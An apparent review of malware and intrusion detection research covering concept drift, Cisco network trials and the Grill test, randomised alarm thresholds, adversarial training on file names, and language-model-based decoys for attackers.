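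A detector can look very different when the test includes clean files. *Trident* (2026) tested Google's Gemini-3 on sandbox reports from another collection, half from malware and half from clean programs. Gemini-3 caught 96% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the clean programs, almost 900 times the 0.01% target.

### How quickly a detector ages

Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) used Avast's private data to measure how concept drift affects detection in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*. They took about 10,000 clean and 10,000 malicious Windows files from each day between July and December 2019. They trained detectors on static features from four weeks at a time and set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Detectors trained on files from July and early August caught only 60–75% of the malware in some weeks of October, while those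 trained on files from September caught over 95%. The decline was not steady, and the older detectors caught over 80% in one week of late November.

A company can limit this loss by retraining often, so the researchers argue that a new method for dealing with drift should beat a freshly retrained detector, not an old one. To see how much improvement was still possible, they also trained a detector on some data from the test period, which would be impossible in practice. On Avast's data, this detector was only slightly better than one retrained weekly. On EMBER, a public dataset with monthly dates, the difference in detection rate grew from about 5 percentage points to over 12.

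The false-positive rate also drifts over time. The researchers chose each threshold on data from the training period, and on later data the rate was usually slightly above the target and in a few periods much higher. An operator who relies on the original measurement will therefore tend to expect too few false alarms.

More recent malware also causes drift, though not always as much as Emotet did. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a classifier using EMBER's static features fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. *LFreeDA* (2025) describes existing Windows malware datasets as largely outdated and tests month by month on malware from 2024. Its clean files have no dates, so the researchers assumed that clean software changes little over time. The test therefore cannot show whether new legitimate programs cause more false alarms.

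### The 2016 trial on Cisco's networks

The Cisco trials tested whole computers, at close to the natural rate of infection. Pevný and Somol trained their networks on traffic from 500 large organisations, recorded on seven days picked at random between November 2015 and February 2016. Infections were scarce, so they added infected computers from 25 more days. The training data covered about 20 million computers, 172,013 of them infected. On the test day, March 7, 2016, about 3,000 of some 3 million computers were infected.

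Pevný and Somol compared six network designs, each with three different penalties for false alarms. The simpler designs with maximum pooling overfitted, and the most complicated design with mean pooling also had a large gap between training and test results. The gap was smaller for the other designs with mean pooling. In some designs, precision also dropped sharply at a certain recall, which they attribute to infections that their 36 features could not reveal.

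They published precision-recall curves instead of exact figures, and compared all 18 networks on a single day. The comparison between pooling functions is probably more reliable than the absolute precision, because the same faulty labels applied to every network.

### The 2017 traffic and the Grill test

Pevný and Dědič's trial, published in 2020, used traffic from more than 500 Cisco customers between October 5 and November 3, 2017. They trained the detector on the October traffic and tested it on traffic from November 3. Cisco's system had already discarded the least suspicious 93% of the traffic, so the results apply to a detector that receives traffic filtered in this way.

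The dataset has more than 10¹³ web addresses according to the paper's text, but the numbers in its table add up to about 3.8 billion. The smaller figure is more plausible. According to Pevný and Somol, Cisco's system processed about 10¹⁰ requests a day, which would come to only 3 × 10¹¹ in a month, even before filtering.

Pevný and Dědič measured precision both per request and per computer, and the two can differ widely. Suppose that a detector catches all 1,000 malicious requests from one infected computer and raises one false alarm on each of ten clean computers. Precision is 99% per request but only 9% per computer, because ten of the eleven flagged computers are clean. The researchers gave each computer the highest score of any of its requests or five-minute windows, because any alarm can trigger an investigation.

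On this measure, both MIL models kept precision above 95%, while the random forest and a convolutional network called eXpose had precision below 50% and worse recall. The test day had at most about 7,300 infected computers and about 1.5 million clean ones. Even if a MIL model found every infection, precision above 95% would mean fewer than 400 false alarms that day, or less than 0.03% of the clean computers.

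The date split was a weak test, though, because the test day came just after the training period and contained no new malware campaign. Only about 12.6% of its domains were missing from the training data. The model reads server names, so it could have done well partly by memorising the blacklist.

The Grill test, named after its main author, Martin Grill, addresses this weakness:

1. The researchers divide the malicious server names in the test data at random into five groups, or folds.
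2. They train five classifiers, each with one fold missing from its training data.
3. They score each malicious sample with the classifier that never learned about its server.
4. They score each clean sample with the average of all five classifiers.

A second version holds out malware families instead of servers. In both versions, the researchers either remove the held-out samples from the training data, as if the threat were new, or relabel them as clean, as if the blacklist had missed it. Relabelling is harsher because it teaches the classifier the wrong answer. The number of test samples stays the same, so the results can be compared with the ordinary test. A small flaw is that averaging five scores makes extreme values less likely than with a single score, which may slightly reduce false alarms.

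The MIL models generalised better than the random forest. Measured per computer, the forest's performance improved when its training data omitted or mislabelled some families. Pevný and Dědič think the forest had overfitted to families that were common in October but rare on the test day.

The researchers expected the model that reads five minutes of traffic to detect new threats best, since it has more evidence, but it generalised worse than the model that reads one address at a time. They could not explain this, although they suggest that it may have had too few training examples. The result matters because they recommend the five-minute model, the one that needs only easily obtained labels for whole computers.

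### Scores that rest on a few computers

Pevný and Dědič also measured how often the five-minute model identified the type of infection:

| Type | Infected computers in the test | Families | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially unwanted applications | 2,449 | 14 | 99.5% |
| Ad injectors | 1,804 | 33 | 85.2% |
| Spam tracking | 108 | 7 | 11.9% |
| Money scams | 23 | 2 | 41.7% |
| Ransomware | 4 | 1 | 100% |
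| Cryptocurrency miners | 3 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Banking trojans | 2 | 1 | 96.7% |

The perfect score on ransomware is weak evidence. A detector that recognised only half of all computers with ransomware would still have a one in 16 chance of catching all four. All four also had the same family of ransomware, the only ransomware family in the training data, so the score doesn't measure how well the detector recognises other families.

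The paper describes these percentages as per-computer results, but a score based on three computers cannot be 99.8%, even averaged over ten repetitions. The researchers probably counted five-minute windows instead, which would let a few computers with long-running infections dominate a score.

Pevný and Dědič also compared the models on public data, the CSIC 2010 collection of about 61,000 automatically generated requests to a single online shop. eXpose had slightly better recall than the MIL model, and the random forest came last. CSIC is a poor test of the researchers' main claim because it contains attacks on a website rather than traffic from infected computers, and because they split it at random. However, it is the only comparison in the paper that outsiders can repeat.

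## Defending a detector against attackers who adapt

The trials on Cisco's and Avast's data used malware already in circulation. They show how well a detector detects later threats in general, but not how well it detects an attack by someone who studies that detector and changes the attack until it evades detection. Any claim of robustness against such an attacker depends on what the attacker knows, wants and can change.

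AIC's researchers have published two defences based on different assumptions. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) make the alarm threshold unpredictable. In *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings*, Galovič, Bošanský and Lisý (2021) train a malware classifier on altered file names.

| The attacker | Random threshold | Training on altered names |
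|---|---|---|
| Knows | The detector and the odds of each threshold, but not the one in force | The whole classifier, including its weights |
| Wants | The most damage for the least risk of detection | A wrong verdict |
| Can change | The strength of the attack | The names of the files a program uses |

### An unpredictable threshold

Lisý and colleagues use the example of an attacker who tries to enter a server by guessing passwords. Guessing faster improves the chance of success but is easier to notice. If the operator investigates when guesses reach a fixed threshold, an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it. Lowering the threshold slows the attacker but causes more false alarms about users who have forgotten their passwords. The researchers propose that the operator draw the threshold at random.

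An invented example shows why this can lead to a smaller loss than any fixed threshold. If the detector misses an attack, the loss equals the attack's strength, which is either 1 or 2. A strict threshold stops only attacks of strength 2 and adds a loss of 0.6 from false alarms, while a lenient one stops neither attack and adds no loss from false alarms.

| Threshold | Attacker's best choice | Expected damage | False alarms | Total cost |
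|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | Strength 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Always lenient | Strength 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each half the time | Either | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

An attack of strength 2 passes half the time with the even mix, so its expected damage is 1, the same as for strength 1. Using the strict threshold more often would add false alarms without reducing the damage, while using it less often would make the stronger attack worthwhile again.

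A penalty for getting caught, such as a blocked internet address, makes attackers easier to deter. If the penalty is 2, the attacker has no reason to prefer strength 2 once the operator uses the strict threshold a quarter of the time. The total cost is then 1.15, if the attacker chooses the weaker attack when both are equally good. The operator can ensure this by using the strict threshold slightly more often.

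### The game and its solution

In the full game, the defender chooses a threshold *t* from a continuous range and the attacker chooses a strength *s*. The attack passes if *s* ≤ *t*. Some attackers do not adapt at all, so each threshold also has a background cost,

*b*(*t*) = *c* × *f*(*t*) + (1 − *r*(*t*)) × *m*(*t*),

where *f* is the false-positive rate, *r* the recall on ordinary attacks, *c* the cost of false alarms and *m* the cost of a missed attack. If there are *k* adaptive attackers for every ordinary one, an adaptive attack that passes costs a further *k* × *m*(*s*).

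The attacker gains *g*(*s*) from an attack that passes and loses *q* if caught. Let *D*(*s*) be the probability that the defender draws a threshold below *s*. The attacker's expected gain is then

(1 − *D*(*s*)) × *g*(*s*) − *D*(*s*) × *q*,

or zero for not attacking.

Lisý and colleagues solve the game in two ways. In a Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at the same time, and neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender first commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker responds knowing those probabilities but not the result of each draw. The Stackelberg model suits a detector that anyone can obtain, because an attacker can test attacks on a private copy.

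Commitment can lower the defender's cost. In the invented example with a penalty of 2, the cost is 1.15 with commitment (the Stackelberg equilibrium) and 1.3 without it (the Nash equilibrium). Without commitment, the attacker also has to be unpredictable and uses strength 2 in 30% of attacks, some of which get past the detector.

To compute a Stackelberg solution, the researchers replace the continuous range with a finite list of thresholds. For each strength the attacker might choose, a linear program finds the probabilities for the thresholds that minimize the defender's loss while making that strength the attacker's best choice. The solution is the set of probabilities with the lowest loss overall. With 100 thresholds, the computation took at most 10 seconds.

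The researchers also prove that if neither *b* nor *k* × *m* varies by more than Δ between neighbouring thresholds, the defender's loss with the best mix from the finite list is at most 2Δ higher than with the best mix from the whole range. For losses on a scale from 0 to 1, about 120 thresholds keep this increase within 5% if *b* is convex, as it seemed to be for their detectors. In some games no finite list is exactly optimal, because the defender has to raise *D*(*s*) smoothly to make every strength unprofitable.

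In the game, engineers also can't rely on a common shortcut for improving a detector's poor recall at some false-positive rate. The shortcut is to switch at random between a stricter and a more lenient setting, which gives the same false-positive rate with better recall. An adaptive attacker will respond to the two new settings and not to the one they replaced, so the damage may be quite different.

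### What randomising saved

Lisý and colleagues used detection curves measured on a real network intrusion detection system. They set *c* to 15, *k* to 1 and *q* to 2, and let the attacker's gain rise linearly with strength, up to about 10. In two detailed examples, the Stackelberg mix reduced the defender's loss by over 10% compared with the best fixed threshold. Across 34 more curves, it reduced the loss by 5% to 20%, averaging 15%, while the Nash mix reduced it by 0.5% to 14%, averaging 9%.

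Most of the benefit came from randomizing the threshold. A fixed threshold chosen with adaptive attackers in mind was only slightly better than one chosen without considering them. Randomizing between two thresholds was enough for a substantial saving.

These savings are calculations from assumed costs, and nobody attacked the system to check them. They also depend on settings that few operators would accept. In one solution, the defender spends 13.5% of the time at a threshold with a false-positive rate just below 80%, which by itself would raise alarms on roughly 10% of all harmless events. The detailed examples used ten evenly spaced thresholds, with false-positive rates about 11 percentage points apart, so they are of little use for judging detectors that have to keep that rate near 0.01%.

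How well a random threshold deters attackers also depends on the penalty for being caught. If a strong attack has an even chance of passing, an attacker who can make five independent attempts will get at least one through 97% of the time. Blocking an address makes it harder for someone guessing passwords to keep trying, but malware authors can produce a new file with almost no effort, so a random threshold would probably deter them less.

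### Later theory on randomised classifiers

Lisý and colleagues took the detector's score as given and randomised only the threshold. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, let the defender choose any classifier. Their defender also faces one of several types of attacker and knows only how likely each type is.

They prove that the defender still needs only a random threshold, provided that it applies to the right score. Suppose that an attacker gains *u*(*v*) if an input *v* passes and loses *d*(*v*) if the defender catches it. To hold the attacker's expected gain to *G*, the defender has to flag *v* with a probability of at least

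(*u*(*v*) − *G*) / (*u*(*v*) + *d*(*v*)),

or zero if this is negative. Flagging it more often would only add false alarms. With several types of attacker, the defender computes this probability for each type and uses the largest. To put the strategy into practice, the defender draws a number between 0 and 1 for each decision and flags *v* if its required probability is at least that large.

The formula gives the same answer as the invented example. For *G* = 1 and no penalty, the defender should catch no attacks of strength 1 and half of those of strength 2. With a penalty of 2, the share for strength 2 falls to a quarter.

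Training has to find only one value of *G* for each type of attacker, however many features an input has. Roussillon and Loiseau tried this on 284,807 card transactions, assuming that a fraudster gains the full amount of a payment that passes and loses nothing if caught. The defender flagged €700 payments with a probability of about 0.9 or only 0.1, depending on the cost of a false alarm. The theory supports random thresholds, but on a score derived from the attacker's gains and losses, which a security company may not know. It also assumes that, apart from false alarms, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

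*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that seems at first to contradict this. It considers an attacker who can move each input by a limited distance to cause as many wrong verdicts as possible. The attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities but not the random draw. Under attack, the error rate of a random mix is the average error rate of its members minus a term called the matching penny gap. The gap is positive when an attacker could fool each of several classifiers separately but could not fool all of them with the same alteration. In one small example, no single linear classifier had an error rate below 1/3 under attack, but an even mix of two had an error rate of 1/4.

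Gnecco Heredia and colleagues then prove that for every randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. The deterministic classifier flags an input when the randomised one would flag it with a probability above some cutoff. The randomised classifier's error rate is at least the average of the deterministic classifiers' error rates over all cutoffs, so at least one cutoff does as well or better. But the resulting classifier may be more complex than any of the classifiers in the randomised mix, and the theorem fails with more than two classes.

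Thresholds on a single score have no matching penny gap, because the alteration that lowers a malicious file's score the most will fool every threshold that any alteration could fool. By this measure, the random threshold of Lisý and colleagues is no better than the best fixed one.

The papers disagree because they assume different goals for the attacker. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues count all wrong verdicts equally, whereas Lisý and colleagues assume that weaker attacks do less damage. If both attack strengths in the invented example did damage of 1, the defender would lose 1 with the lenient threshold and more with any mix. A random threshold is therefore useful against password guessing, where a slower attack is less likely to succeed, but not against malware that does just as much harm when disguised.

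### Training on altered file names

Galovič and colleagues studied the second situation. Their classifier receives a bag of the names of files that a program opened or created. Malware authors often change these names, so the researchers had to work out how such changes could evade a classifier before they could train one to resist them.

Ordinary training chooses the weights *w* that give the smallest average error on the training samples. Adversarial training instead solves a minimax problem:

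minimise over *w* the average over all samples *i* of [ the maximum over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *δ*; *w*), *yᵢ*) ].

Here *xᵢ* is a program in numerical form, *yᵢ* its label, *S* the set of permitted alterations and *L* a measure of the classifier's error. The inner step searches for the alteration of each program that most increases the error. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered programs. The researchers also kept the unaltered programs in the training data. The inner search is approximate, so the classifier is not guaranteed to withstand an attacker who searches better.

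Numbers can't be added to a file name, so an encoder network turns each name into a list of 128 numbers, and a decoder network turns the list back into a name. The simplest form of adversarial training alters these lists and trains the classifier on them. But an altered list may not correspond to any file name. Decoding it and encoding the result can give a different list, which the classifier may already label correctly. In that case, the classifier is being trained against an attack that no program could carry out.

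The researchers' own method decodes each altered list into names, encodes the names again and counts the attack only if the classifier still gives the wrong verdict. Accuracy on unaltered programs was 93.59% without adversarial training, 91.84% after training on altered lists and 91.18% after training on decoded names. The last figure means over a third more mistakes than before. In return, the string-trained classifier withstood more attacks:

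| Classifier used to build the attacks | Withstood by the vector-trained classifier | Withstood by the string-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.95% | 95.20% |
| Vector-trained | 65.43% | 90.95% |
| String-trained | 76.84% | 85.05% |

The paper's text calls these figures attack success rates, which would make the string-trained classifier the weaker one. But its argument treats higher figures as better, and another table labels similar figures "robustness".

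String training leads by about 20 percentage points (85.05% to 65.43%) against attacks built on the model itself, but by only about five points when the attacker works from the undefended classifier. The method's benefit therefore depends heavily on whether attackers can obtain the model in use.

Training with stronger alterations generally made a classifier more robust but less accurate. A classifier given the mildest string training was 92.19% accurate and withstood 94.62% of attacks built on the undefended classifier, while one given the strongest was 88.02% accurate and withstood 98.29%. A classifier given the strongest vector training withstood 97.45%, but its accuracy fell to 82.21%. Each figure comes from a single classifier, so small differences mean little.

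### What the robustness figures leave out

Galovič and colleagues tested on private data from an antivirus company's emulator. They split the data by date, so the accuracy figures include some effect of concept drift. But the attacks change only file names, and a real attacker could also change which files a program uses or how it behaves in other ways, so the figures are too optimistic.

The results may be too pessimistic because the experiment does not check that an altered program would still run. Programs often depend on particular file names, so some of the successful attacks may be impossible in practice. The researchers also do not report results for malicious and clean programs separately, although only malware writers have a reason to evade the classifier.

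The researchers do not report recall at a false-positive rate near 0.01%, the figure a company would most need when deciding whether to use the method. The 2.4-point loss in accuracy could come mostly from false alarms or mostly from missed malware, and recall at a much stricter threshold could fall by far more than 2.4 points.

### Decoys for intruders already inside

Decor, a project by Muris Sladić and Sebastián García, is based on the assumption that some attackers will get past any detector. It targets intruders who enter a company's network with a stolen password. According to the AI Center's *AI Deception Project Takes Top Prize at CTU*, Decor places decoys along the routes employees use to reach real systems and redirects attackers to a controlled environment in the cloud. The team says a company can set it up in under 30 minutes without installing anything or giving access to customer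 data.

García hopes Decor can keep an attacker busy for two or three hours, which could help even against fast attacks. In December 2026, CDR.cz's *Hackeři získali s AI nebezpečnou výhodu. Americké úřady vydaly varování* reported a warning from the American cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers using AI sometimes gain high-level access in less than three hours. But no published measurement shows that Decor delays attackers that long. When the Czech Technical University in Prague (2026) reported on the project on June 30, the team was still preparing it for the market. Sladić told CTU FEE, the university's electrical engineering faculty, that the team had tested it in the laboratory and in limited real environments, but gave no figures.

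There are results for an earlier system from the same laboratory, *VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models to imitate a Linux command line, a database, an email server and a web server. The model writes the replies a real machine would give but never runs the attacker's commands, so the attacker cannot use them to break out of the decoy.

The researchers randomly assigned 89 people to either a real Ubuntu system or the imitation command line and asked them to steal the key to a cryptocurrency wallet without being noticed. Only about 30% of those who received the imitation thought it was real. If the participants expected a possible decoy, they may have been more suspicious than an ordinary intruder, which would make this a demanding test.

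The researchers also put ten copies on the internet, where the model answered over 90% of commands correctly. But at 90%, if mistakes are independent, only about a third of attackers would see ten correct answers in a row. The model can also lose information from a long session, and it starts over when the record becomes too long for it to process. The command line used a version of GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025, so a newer model might do better.

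The controlled test of VelLMes used human participants, but intruders increasingly use language models. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI attacker that identified decoys correctly in 97% of cases when told what to look for, and in 19% otherwise. Decoys, like detectors, may therefore need to change often once attackers learn their characteristics.

The Stratosphere Laboratory also lists work on attackers who try to get help from an AI model rather than evade its detection. One example is AlquistCoder, a small programming assistant trained on synthetic examples to write code with fewer security flaws and to avoid giving practical help with malicious requests.
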